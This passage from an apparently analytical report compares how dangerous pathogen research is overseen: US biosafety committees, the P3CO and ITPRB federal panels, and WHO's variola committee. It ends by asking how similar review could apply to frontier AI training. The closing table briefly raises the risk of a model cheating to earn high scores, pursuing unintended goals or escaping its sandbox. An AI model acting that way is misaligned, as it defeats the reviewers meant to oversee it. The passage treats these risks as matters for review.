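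Johnson's argument is strongest for accidents that an institution would have to pay for or explain. If a technician falls ill, the university faces an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit. That prospect, like liability in general, is too weak a restraint when the danger is a pandemic, which investigators might never trace to its source. Local review is therefore easiest to defend for the large volume of routine work, where the harm would stay close to the laboratory and reviewers mainly need to know the building.

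### Can two outside members change a decision?

Two outsiders can block a decision by themselves only on a very small committee. If five members decide by majority and one insider has to withdraw, the outsiders can tie the vote against the two remaining insiders. On a committee of 15, they would need six insiders to join them. The Guidelines give the outsiders no veto and do not require either one to attend.

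Community members may still influence a plan by asking about it. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark observed, a community member doubted whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them apart. An objection like this can lead to a new condition on the plan even without a vote. This member had expertise in clinical research, and a layperson might not have seen the problem.

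In GAO's survey, 76% of chairs said they would have kept their outside members even without the requirement. About 70% agreed that outsiders raised community concerns, suggested worthwhile improvements and made the review of colleagues' proposals more impartial. Fewer chairs, 42% at public-sector institutions and 63% at companies, thought outsiders raised scientific issues the committee would otherwise have missed. Chairs have some reason to speak well of their committees, and GAO did not count how many decisions outsiders had changed.

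GAO found that outside members' most common background was genetic engineering, which committee chairs rated as the least useful for the role. Only about a quarter of committees had an outside member from public health. Undark found in 2022 that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Such members can follow a technical argument, but they are likely to share the researchers' view of which risks are acceptable.

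In Boston, all research in level 3 or level 4 laboratories also needs approval from a committee outside the institution, convened by the city's public health commission. The city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest proposals. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the process can delay research and does not necessarily make anyone safer, though she was speaking for an institution under review. She also said that the council had never used its power, so the practical effect of that step is unknown.

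### NIH's draft Biosafety Policy

NIH began work on replacing the Guidelines in September 2025. It held six regional listening sessions, received more than 200 comments and published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final version for the autumn. That version would take effect six months after publication, so the present rules will apply until at least April 2027.

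The draft policy would widen the committees' work from engineered genetic material to both natural and engineered agents that may endanger human health, though it would no longer cover engineered plants. The current Guidelines can leave out an unmodified virus that causes severe disease, even though they cover a harmless engineered bacterium.

To make room for the extra work, the draft would let a single member or a small group approve some lower-risk research on the committee's behalf. The current rules forbid this (NIH, 2026, table of changes), although the surveys suggest that many committees were doing it anyway. The draft would be stricter in some cases. Scientists creating a transgenic mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment can now start as soon as they file a notice, but under the draft they would have to wait for at least one member's approval. No approval would last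 longer than three years.

The draft would require members to withdraw over any conflict of interest, not just a direct financial interest or involvement in the project. It does not define "conflict of interest", and it lets members who have withdrawn count towards the quorum. If a committee of five needed three members present and one of the three withdrew, the other two could approve a project.

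The public would see much more, because institutions would have to post their current list of members, their minutes on a standard template and a report of every incident that the policy requires laboratories to report, including minor ones that do not go to NIH. NIH would approve each institution's written assurance of compliance for up to four years, but its listed duties still do not include regular inspection of committees. Journalists, neighbours and rival scientists who read the institutions' websites would do most of the checking, which would cost less than an audit but be less reliable.

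Biosafety professionals had asked for some of this. ABSA International (2026), their main association, wrote to NIH in March, before the draft appeared, supporting wider coverage and lighter review for low-risk work. It would also have let committees delegate review of some well-understood experiments with engineered agents that cause treatable or usually mild human disease. The draft reserves those experiments for the full committee. ABSA also wanted biosafety committees to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. Comments from its members were often blunter. One noted that biosafety staff were almost all speaking for themselves and not for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders were not interested. Another wanted NIH to examine how effective each committee is and to consider an institution's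 safety record when awarding grants.

ABSA also asked NIH to let institutions decide how to choose community members, because limits on how far away they may live and concerns about perceived conflicts of interest make it hard to find anyone. The shortage may be real, but this change would give institutions more control over the only members they do not already employ. Biosafety Now, a campaign group that favours stricter oversight, called instead for public involvement to be central to the policy and for the rules to be written into law, in a meeting summarised by NIH (2026). At another meeting, also summarised by NIH (2026), microbiologists suggested giving biosafety officers more power in place of NIH approval for certain experiments. Officers with that power would need protection from employers who disliked their decisions, which the draft does not provide.

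### The institutional review entity

The July 2026 policy that created the ITPRB also requires a local body for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, called an institutional review entity. It must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such research, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research they review. The United States Government encourages institutions to add members of the local community and of the IBC, but does not require either. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their entities, but the policy is unclear about which institutions must do so. One passage lists those that propose or support such research, while another lists all that receive federal money for the life sciences.

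If a researcher thinks that an experiment may qualify, the researcher and the entity write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the work, the two prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which go to the ITPRB. Once the work is funded, the entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The entity therefore helps to write the case that the national panel will judge. This should make the case better informed, because the researcher knows the experiment and the other members know the field. It also makes the members partly responsible for the proposal, so they may be slow to find fault with it later. The policy bans conflicts of interest but does not define them. A broad reading would exclude anyone whose employer stands to receive the grant, while a narrow one would exclude only those with a stake in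 the particular project and let a university fill all five seats with its own professors.

An experiment that engineers a virus would still go to the IBC, whose two outside members could ask whether the laboratory can contain it. But the separate review entity that must consider whether the possible benefits justify the danger to the public need not include anyone from outside the university.

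## Review by the government that pays: departmental panels and public accountability

A university that reviews its own experiment stands to win a grant. The federal agency that awards the grant does not profit in the same way, but it invited proposals on the subject, and its peer reviewers have already approved the science before a specialist panel considers whether the work is too dangerous. From 2017, the federal health department (HHS) sent the riskiest proposals to its own panel, the P3CO review group, named after a policy on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". Under the July 2026 policy, the ITPRB, whose name includes the word "independent", replaces that system.

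### To whom, for what and with what consequence

A panel's accountability depends on whom it answers to, what it answers for, and what happens if it does badly. A company's auditors, for example, answer to the shareholders for the accuracy of the accounts, and the shareholders can replace or sue them. A review panel may have to answer for its procedure, such as whether the required experts took part, and for its judgment, such as whether the benefits of an experiment justified the danger. Outsiders need a list of members to check the procedure, and they need the panel's reasoning to check the judgment.

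The P3CO group answered to HHS, which had set it up and knew who its members were, but the public knew much less. The public health researchers Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) complained in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that outsiders could not tell at what level of government officials approved an experiment. They wanted the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval. The director already has to sign before anyone deliberately makes a microbe resistant to a drug, if the resistance could make the disease harder to control. Congress could have questioned the secretary about the group's decisions or changed the law, but it would first have needed to know what the group had decided and why.

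### How a project reached the P3CO group

HHS published its rules for the group in December 2017. They applied to proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness and death. Inglesby and Lipsitch list the ten fields the group had to cover: scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, the development and availability of medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and drugs), law, ethics, public health preparedness and response, biodefence, the federal rules on especially dangerous agents, and public health policy. The list is broad, but "scientific research" is so vague that a panel could have met the requirement without including anyone who had worked on the virus in question.

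According to GAO, a virologist who wanted a grant from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections, first needed approval from her own institution's committee. NIH's peer reviewers then rated the science and considered whether her laboratory, staff and procedures could handle the hazards. If NIAID was considering funding the proposal, its own committee decided whether HHS needed to review it. If so, the virologist could go on to that review, change or remove the dangerous part, or submit a new proposal. If the project still needed review, NIAID sent it to the P3CO group with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The group decided whether the work was acceptable for HHS to fund, and NIAID then made or refused the award.

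The agency that wanted to fund the work therefore decided what the panel saw. If NIAID's committee wrongly concluded that a proposal fell outside the policy, the panel would have no chance to disagree. The committee could also settle a case early by telling the researcher she could drop an experiment. This may often have been the safest outcome, but it left the public with no record of what she had proposed or why officials objected.

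An episode from 2016, before the P3CO group existed, suggests how such a committee can go wrong. A committee of NIH scientists was deciding which projects came under the funding pause of October 2014. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members discussed whether a proposal for work on high-risk coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, but relied on assumptions and let it through without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group critical of NIH, so its reading of the emails may be unsympathetic. The emails also don't show that an outside panel would have stopped the project, though such a panel would have had less reason to give a colleague's grant the benefit of the doubt.

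### Four projects

The P3CO group had reviewed only four projects when the new policy replaced it. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews, gives the outcomes in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Referred | Subject | The group's conclusion | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could come to spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
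| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The panel turned down the dangerous part of two of the four projects, so its approval was not automatic. For the two it approved, it recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID wrote them into the terms of the awards. The panel also concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well.

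These two were also the projects NIH had already committed to. They had passed peer review in 2013 and received money, which NIH redirected to other work during the pause. A panel may find it harder to refuse work that its own department already supports. The panel may also simply have judged these two proposals better, and four cases are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

The number of cases that NIAID's committee considered and did not refer would be more informative, but it is not public. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents listed in the policies on dual-use research. Most of these probably had nothing to do with enhancing a pandemic pathogen, so the figure doesn't show that NIAID held any back. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many proposals nearly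 met the criteria for referral and the committee's reason for not referring each one.

### Secret members and unpublished reasons

The public learned of the first two approvals from a press report in January 2019. HHS had not announced them, and a year later Inglesby and Lipsitch found that it had still not disclosed who took part in the review or published the analysis behind it. This appeared to conflict with the White House guidance on which HHS had based its rules, which asked agencies to be transparent "to the maximum extent possible" about projects they funded.

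Besides the reviewers' names, Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted HHS to publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before it paid for an experiment. They also wanted most of the experts to come from outside the funding agency, its parent department and its sister agencies, though they accepted that full independence might not be practical. Under their proposal, state health authorities would also have to approve each experiment, because an epidemic would begin among their residents.

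NIH does not publish its reviews of ordinary grant applications, so the demand to publish reviews of pandemic pathogen research needs some justification. Inglesby and Lipsitch point out that if NIH funds the wrong ordinary grant, the loss is the research it could have funded instead. A mistake about a pandemic pathogen could harm people everywhere, and they argue that public safety should outweigh a scientist's wish to keep plans from competitors. They would still let officials withhold experimental details that could weaken the researchers' competitive position, provided the reasons for the decision remained clear.

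In 2023, GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that HHS tell the public more about the review, including who took part, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. It also recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that officials would identify proposals for review consistently. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and it had not carried out either one by December 2025. By then, HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade.

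GAO's 2026 report found that HHS agencies had reasonable procedures for assessing risks, in line with federal biosafety guidance, but GAO did not judge whether the reviewers had reached the right decisions. Its criticism was again about openness. Agencies were giving other parts of the government information on the outcomes of their reviews and the precautions they required, but did not regularly publish it. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they were not required to. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured publishing general information, such as how many proposals an agency had turned down because of the risk.

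GAO recommended that HHS publish such information and keep it up to date. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about the research and its precautions once the new policy was in place. GAO cannot make a department act on its recommendations, but it can embarrass the department and give Congress material for a new law.

HHS could have published more without revealing secrets. The Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS runs with the agriculture department, regulates laboratories that hold especially dangerous microbes and toxins. Its annual report gives the numbers of restricted experiments the program reviewed, approved and denied.

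### Should reviewers stay anonymous?

Harassment and pressure are the best reasons for keeping reviewers' names secret. Since COVID-19, a reviewer who approves a coronavirus experiment could well receive threats, and one who rejects it may later need a reference or a favourable review from the scientist who lost the grant. Good candidates who expect either may refuse to serve, and those who do serve may be less frank in their written reviews.

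But anonymity protects reviewers only from people who don't know who they are. The department that convenes a secret panel knows its members and can pressure any of them, or replace one who objects too often, without outsiders noticing. Publishing the names would make reviewers safer from this pressure, because journalists and members of Congress could ask why someone had left.

Publishing reviewers' names lets other people look for conflicts of interest. A reviewer may forget, or prefer not to mention, an old collaboration that colleagues in the field would recognise. The names would also show whether the panel leaned one way from the start, which matters a great deal on this subject. GAO interviewed eight experts on gain-of-function research of concern. Four thought it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. A department could fill a panel with well-qualified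 people from either side and have a good idea of the result in advance.

A panel can publish its list of members without revealing who said what. NIH already does this for the committees that review ordinary grant applications, and it now also posts the members of every registered IBC. A volunteer who helps approve a routine experiment at a small college is therefore easier to identify than anyone who judged the four projects in the table. A general fear of harassment is a good reason to keep individual votes private, but not to withhold every member's name. If a member faces a specific threat, the panel could withhold that one name and have an outside inspector check the person's qualifications and ties.

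### What the ITPRB has to do

The July 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints. It requires the ITPRB to provide the names of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It also requires an annual public report on the body's recommendations, excluding details that could compromise security, trade secrets or personal information. In an accompanying announcement, the United States Government promises a "public-facing" body that will evaluate research rigorously and impartially.

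The United States Government did not specify who should receive the names, so a list sent to the funding agencies might be enough. The body itself also confirms that there are no conflicts of interest, and the policy does not define that term either.

The policy adds many required fields to the P3CO list, including microbiology, national security and agricultural preparedness. Experts on countermeasures must cover animals as well as people. The policy drops law from the list, but the body may add any field it considers relevant. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies and the State Department must have a chance to contribute their knowledge. The policy does not set the size of the panel or the balance between officials and outside experts, nor does it reserve a seat for the public.

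The ITPRB's task also differs from that of the P3CO group, which asked whether research on an enhanced pathogen was acceptable to fund. The ITPRB has to make sure that a proposal is not dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may no longer fund at all. Its members have to decide whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and could have "significant negative societal consequences", and two careful panels could read these phrases differently. They may also weigh the value of new vaccines or drugs against the possible harm. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for these judgments. Publishing the criteria would also make the ITPRB easier to hold to account, because outsiders could compare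 each decision with them.

The body should finish within 90 days of receiving the file, where practicable. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when research is critical to national security, a department head can consult two senior White House officials and then ask for a review within 30 days. The request is allowed only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. Judging that is much of the reviewers' job, so they would start an urgent case knowing that a department head had already decided that the benefits were greater.

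The new system clearly improves how cases are chosen for review. Funding agencies still screen proposals, but they must also look for dangerous work that researchers failed to declare, and the ITPRB may audit a random sample of the declarations that an experiment is harmless. The policy caps these audits at 25% of declarations a year but sets no minimum. If the ITPRB audited 25%, a laboratory that filed five false declarations would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of having at least one examined. If it audited 1%, the chance would be about 5%.

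### How independent is it?

A third party is normally someone other than the two sides, here the researcher and the funder. The ITPRB is clearly separate from the researcher and the university, but much less so from the funding agencies, which set it up. Officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. The policy does not prevent an NIH official from judging a project that NIH wants to fund, unless the body treats employment by the funder as a conflict of interest, as Inglesby and Lipsitch would.

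Having one body for the whole government helps make review more independent, because an official from the agriculture department has little reason to care whether NIH gets its project, and no single agency can easily fill the panel with its own people. But all the agencies involved fund research, and each may review the others' proposals leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

The policy does not say who pays the review body's members, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. The body may settle some of this in its own charter and procedures. It depends for much of its information on an assessment that the researcher and the university's review entity write and the funding agency passes on. But the body can ask for more information and can also hear from the intelligence agencies, which have no stake in the grant.

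The policy calls the body's conclusion a "final recommendation", but the funding agency still makes the decision. A negative recommendation would be hard to ignore. If the body concludes that a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, the agency can fund it only by maintaining that the body misread the definition. The agency can more easily reject a recommendation that only asks for a change to the experiment.

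The ITPRB reports to the funding agencies on each case and to the public once a year. The public report must state what it recommended, but not its reasons or whether the agencies followed its advice. The agencies send the White House annual reports on the projects the ITPRB has reviewed, but the policy does not require them to publish these. A reader of the public report might therefore learn that the ITPRB had objected to an experiment but not whether the experiment went ahead. The policy sets no penalty for a panel that reviews badly, though it does for a researcher who makes a false declaration.

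### The October deadline

The funding agencies had until 18 October 2026, 90 days from 20 July, to establish the body. They do not appear to have announced its creation or named its members, but they may have set it up without publicity.

Researchers have a strong interest in whether the review panel has members. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to the institutions it funds, explains that potentially dangerous projects can go forward only when both the panel and the agencies' detailed guidance, due in mid-November, are in place. NIH suspended funding for such projects in June 2025. If the panel has no members, the work stays suspended, even where a competent panel would have found it safe. An administration that wanted the research to resume would have a reason to appoint members quickly, and perhaps to be less careful about whom it chose.

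### Calls for a separate regulator

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that experts in infectious disease and biosafety fear the policy's limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The effect depends partly on the ITPRB, whose members will judge the borderline cases. A panel with no working virologist could easily mistake a routine experiment for a dangerous one.

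Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy. He is particularly pleased that reviewers will judge the grey areas case by case, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try. This gives the panel a great deal of discretion, so its independence matters even more than it would if members only checked proposals against a list.

In a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan calls for a binding standard set and enforced by "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies ..." In the U.S. Congress, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a separate board for federal funding decisions.

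A separate regulator would have no grants of its own to defend, and it could publish an unwelcome decision without embarrassing its parent department. It might be too cautious, however. The public would blame it for an accident it had allowed, but would never hear about a vaccine that wasn't developed because it had blocked the research. A legal duty to weigh the benefits and publish its reasons would reduce this problem. Like any panel, it would also struggle to find experts with no ties to the field.

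Chan's proposal could also cover research done without federal money, which no reform of the ITPRB could do, because the ITPRB reviews only proposals for federal funding. A university that receives federal funds must report once a year to its main federal funder on potentially dangerous work that others pay for, but the ITPRB has no say over that work. The US government only encourages companies that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would take a new law.

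## Review by an international committee: smallpox virus research at the WHO

A national regulator has no power over a laboratory abroad, although an epidemic that began there could spread to any country. People in other countries therefore have some claim to take part in the review, and they do for one pathogen, variola, the virus that causes smallpox. In 1999 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened an Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, whose members come from around the world and review experiments with the virus. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and the only known stocks of the virus are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in the Novosibirsk region.

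### A deadline that moved

The committee exists because countries could not agree on when to destroy the virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decided that the laboratories should destroy their stocks in June 1999. In January 1999 WHO consulted an earlier group of experts. It recorded that five favoured keeping to the date, two favoured eventual destruction with a review in five years, and two favoured keeping the virus. In May the Assembly let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. It also asked for a new group of experts to establish what research, if any, countries needed before they could agree on a date.

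The new committee first met in December 1999. Members thought that some further research might be justified, but "under no circumstances" beyond the end of 2002, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). Two years later they recommended extending the deadline because researchers had only just found a way to infect monkeys with the virus, antiviral drugs were unfinished, and members had identified more experiments that needed live virus (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). The Assembly agreed to a further delay on the understanding that research would remain "time-limited and periodically reviewed" (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002), and the laboratories still have the virus.

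These were reasonable grounds for a delay. But the Assembly had made the date of destruction depend on what specialists said remained to be learned about the virus, and specialists are likely to name many open questions about a virus they study.

### From proposal to approval

Under the committee's 1999 plan, five of its members would screen each proposal before the scientists sent it to a funder. They would have four weeks to check whether it fitted the committee's research priorities and deadline. The scientists would also need permission from the laboratory that would host the work. WHO left the funding to governments and other bodies, so unlike an American funding agency, it could not withhold a grant.

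The report of the committee's 2021 meeting (WHO, 2022) describes a case from two decades later. CDC was studying whether mice with human immune cells could stand in for smallpox patients in drug tests. WHO had approved part of this project in 2019 and the rest in 2020, and at the November 2021 meeting CDC asked to extend it. Members received the proposal after the meeting. Seven recommended approval and none opposed it. Because the committee only advises, the decision rested with WHO, which approved the extension in December.

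The two laboratories present their progress to the committee each year, and the committee's report goes to the Assembly. The 2021 report names the members and their employers, lists every project and its approval date, and gives the vote on the mouse study. It discloses far more than HHS did about the P3CO group, although it does not identify the seven reviewers or give their reasons.

Outright refusals are hard to find. WHO notes that the live-virus proposals the subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 were all requests to extend existing approvals. A small group of laboratories that know what the committee will accept may submit little else.

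### Sixteen members from every region

WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* require the director-general to choose experts mainly for their technical ability and experience, and then to aim for the broadest possible international representation. Before appointing an expert to a panel, WHO also consults the expert's national authorities, which gives governments some influence over who is chosen from their country.

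The variola committee started with 16 members drawn from all of WHO's regions, and about 10 advisers from public health, research and regulatory agencies. A recent list from WHO includes three Americans, two members each from Australia, Germany and Spain, and others from Brazil, Canada, China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan and the Republic of the Congo. The chair works at a British defence laboratory. Most members are virologists or other biomedical scientists, but the committee also includes a bioengineer and a safety officer from a university in Karachi.

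A mixed membership makes it harder for one government to dictate the advice, and it may also change what reviewers ask for. In 2021 the members pressed for diagnostic tests that health workers could use in poor countries, and for smallpox research to help against monkeypox (now called mpox), a related disease then spreading in central Africa. Two members who ran laboratories in Kinshasa and Brazzaville would have known the problem at first hand, though the report does not show that they were behind these requests.

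Nationality is a poor guide to independence, however. The member from Kinshasa directed an institute that was working with CDC to evaluate diagnostic tests. Few people study this family of viruses, and many of them know or work with one another, so a committee with members from every continent can still consist largely of one professional circle.

### Seats for the two laboratories

The committee's plan gave each of the two laboratories one of the five seats on the screening group, so together they needed only one more vote for a majority. In 2021 the members from the laboratories became permanent representatives on the full committee, where two votes among about 15 matter much less.

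The representatives are close to the research under review. VECTOR's director sat on the committee in 2021, reported on his laboratory's virus collection, and co-authored the laboratory's clinical trial of a smallpox drug. Alexander Agafonov and Christina Hutson, who presented some of their laboratories' projects at the 2021 meeting, now hold the VECTOR and CDC seats. Inger Damon, a CDC official, had been a member since 2018, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). She has retired from the agency and is now listed among the ordinary members. Employees of drug and vaccine companies also briefed the 2021 meeting about their products.

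Both laboratories have interests in this research beyond publishing scientific papers. In the 2023 slides *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling*, Rosamund Lewis, who heads WHO's smallpox secretariat, lists a drug and a vaccine from VECTOR's programme that were licensed in late 2022.

The laboratories' staff could answer questions about the stocks as witnesses instead of as members. Membership makes them colleagues of the people who judge their work, and the 2021 meeting suggests that this judgment was lenient. The committee agreed by consensus that all 12 of the laboratories' approved projects should continue. Six concerned vaccines or diagnostics, although the committee had twice formally advised that research in those areas no longer needed live virus. When members raised this, the laboratories replied that they used live virus only at the last stage,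 after work with related viruses. The committee asked them to try harder to do without it. The laboratories' answer may well be right, since a smallpox test eventually has to detect smallpox, but a more independent reviewer might have asked for evidence for each project.

### The critics and the 2010 review

The Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows international negotiations for developing countries, complained in 2010 that dangerous research was continuing although the Assembly had repeatedly resolved to destroy the virus. It blamed the United States and Russia for refusing to comply. *4.09 Smallpox eradication*, a briefing in the People's Health Movement archive, says the American government convened an Institute of Medicine committee to provide a scientific rationale for the government's existing policy.

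The critics had more success in opposing genetic engineering. In 2004 the variola committee voted to let the two laboratories insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus, which would speed up the search for drugs, as Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?*. It also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome, according to Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*. Both recommendations needed WHO's approval. In 2007 member states overruled their own experts when the Assembly banned all genetic engineering of the virus, as Lim (2007) reported in *WHA Agrees on "Major Review" of Smallpox Virus Research*.

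The Assembly also ordered a major review of the research for 2010. The variola committee arranged a survey of published and unpublished results, and WHO appointed a separate *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010). A separate group made sense because committee members who had approved the experiments year after year would otherwise have had to judge whether the experiments were still necessary.

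The separate group made less difference than its supporters hoped. According to a briefing archived by the People's Health Movement, the group concluded that no compelling public health reason remained for keeping the virus. The United States proposed a resolution in 2011, but several countries, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, opposed it because they wanted a fixed date for destruction. The Assembly reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy the virus, but put off discussing the date until 2014.

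WHO has answered its critics mostly through procedure. Committee members declare their interests and serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. WHO also publishes the committee's reports, and the latest one listed covers the meeting of 13 and 14 November 2024. The critics have so far lost on the central question of whether to destroy the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's standing advice, reached by consensus, is to keep the virus for research on smallpox and mpox. The Assembly endorsed this advice in 2024 and plans to review it by 2029. The People's Health Movement still calls for destruction.

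### Why the laboratories wait for approval

VECTOR told the committee in 2021 that it had resumed work with live virus after WHO approved its projects. Neither laboratory risks a fine or the loss of a WHO grant, so something else must explain why an advisory committee has this much influence.

Inspectors know which sites hold the virus and what should be there. CDC held 451 samples in 2001, and VECTOR reported 120 strains in 2021. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list 15 visits to the two sites since 2009. The latest, to CDC in spring 2026, found nothing that needed immediate correction, though WHO (2026) asked for a plan to follow up the other findings. The Assembly has required a visit to each site every two years since 2007, but the list shows no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. WHO had planned one for December 2021 after the pandemic caused a delay.

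The Assembly's mandate matters at least as much. Member states agreed in principle to destroy the virus and allowed the laboratories to keep it temporarily for approved research. A laboratory that ran an unapproved experiment would therefore weaken its own country's case for keeping the stocks. The arrangement has also continued despite bad relations between the governments involved. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, yet CDC still admitted the inspectors in 2026.

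This influence covers individual experiments, where the two countries lose little by complying, but it has never been enough to make either of them give up the virus.

### Horsepox

In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper in the journal *PLOS ONE* describing how they had made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is not known to cause serious disease in people, and the team hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine from it. Critics feared that someone could use the same method to recreate smallpox.

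The variola committee oversees research with live variola and the distribution of its DNA. The Canadian experiment involved neither, so the team did not need the committee's approval. The main danger was what other people might learn from the method, which inspections of the freezers in Atlanta and Koltsovo could not affect.

Members of the variola committee knew that the virus's genetic sequence was becoming as important as the stocks. In 2021 they discussed a Swiss laboratory that had received synthetic DNA fragments of the COVID-19 virus on 4 February 2020 and built the virus by 12 February, before Switzerland reported its first case. They observed that eliminating a virus completely would mean removing its sequence from every database. Yet at the same meeting they recommended publishing the sequences of all available variola samples, because the sequences help scientists design tests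 and detect drug resistance. A committee charged with preventing the return of smallpox might weigh these benefits differently from one whose task is to get good research out of the stocks.

### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI training?

AI training partly meets the condition that the sites are known. Inspectors could probably find most of the very large data centres needed to train a leading model from scratch. But there are more of these than the two laboratories authorised to hold smallpox virus, and a developer that already has a capable model can train it further with far less equipment than it took to build.

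AI mostly lacks a physical stock comparable to the stored smallpox virus. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips also run a great deal of harmless work. A model is a file, which makes it more like the virus's genetic sequence than the samples kept in a freezer.

International inspections of AI training runs are possible, but nobody has agreed to them. A WHO team checks a smallpox laboratory's ventilation, staff training and locks without learning anything of great commercial value. Someone inspecting a training run would need to see code, test results and security arrangements that rival companies and foreign intelligence services would want. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in 2026 work on the company's terms, and no international body has a right of entry comparable to the WHO's.

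A committee reviewing AI training would lack the mandate that member states gave the smallpox committee. Governments first agreed that the smallpox virus should be destroyed, and researchers then had to justify each exception. AI developers may train whatever their national law allows, and critics have to make the case for stopping them. Governments also expect much more from advanced AI than the United States and Russia expected from the virus. Since those two countries would not give up a virus of little practical use to them, a committee's advice seems unlikely to persuade a country to give up a lead in AI.

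An international AI committee would therefore start with weaker support than the variola committee had. It would be most likely to succeed with a narrow task that governments had already agreed on, such as checking the containment of the largest training runs.

### Who would sit on an international AI body

The United Nations has come closest to an agreed answer. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research and does not review training plans, but its rules could serve as a model for a body that did.

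WHO's variola committee, with three Americans, would break the limit on nationality. The limit would be more restrictive for AI, because most people who have worked on frontier training are in the United States or China. It would stop either country from dominating, but would exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers. The limit on employers would exclude fewer of them and is arguably more useful, since it prevents one company from supplying a bloc of members.

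The *International AI Safety Report* separates the two aims. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. Similarly, a review body could let country representatives set the questions and the acceptable level of risk, and leave the examination of each plan to specialists chosen for their skill.

Neither model settles how to handle rivals. CDC and VECTOR can sit on the same committee and hear about each other's projects because they have few secrets from each other in this field. An American company would hardly submit its training plan to a panel that included employees of a Chinese competitor, and vice versa. Reviewers from third countries would be more acceptable to both, but fewer of them have trained a frontier model. The panel could also review only containment and monitoring, without seeing the training method. This would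 protect the companies' secrets but make it harder to judge what kind of model the safeguards had to contain.

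## Expertise: what a panel must know and when many judgments beat one

A reviewer who has never trained a frontier model may still be able to tell whether the model's sandbox would contain it. Whether such a reviewer belongs on a panel depends on what the panel has to find out.

### Five kinds of expertise

Experts in the method know how to do the work and where it tends to go wrong. Experts in the hazard know what the product could do to people. Other experts know how to contain the product and prevent its theft, who would suffer from an accident, or how much anyone can conclude from limited evidence.

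| Expertise | A question about a virus experiment | A question about a training plan |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Are these changes likely to let the virus spread through the air? | Could the model earn high scores by cheating? |
| Hazard | How many people would an escaped strain infect and kill? | What could the model do if it pursued a goal nobody intended? |
| Containment and security | Would the cabinets, locks and staff routines hold? | Would the sandbox hold, and could a thief copy the weights? |
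| Affected public | Who would fall ill first, and what risk would they accept? | Who would bear the harm, and what risk would they accept? |
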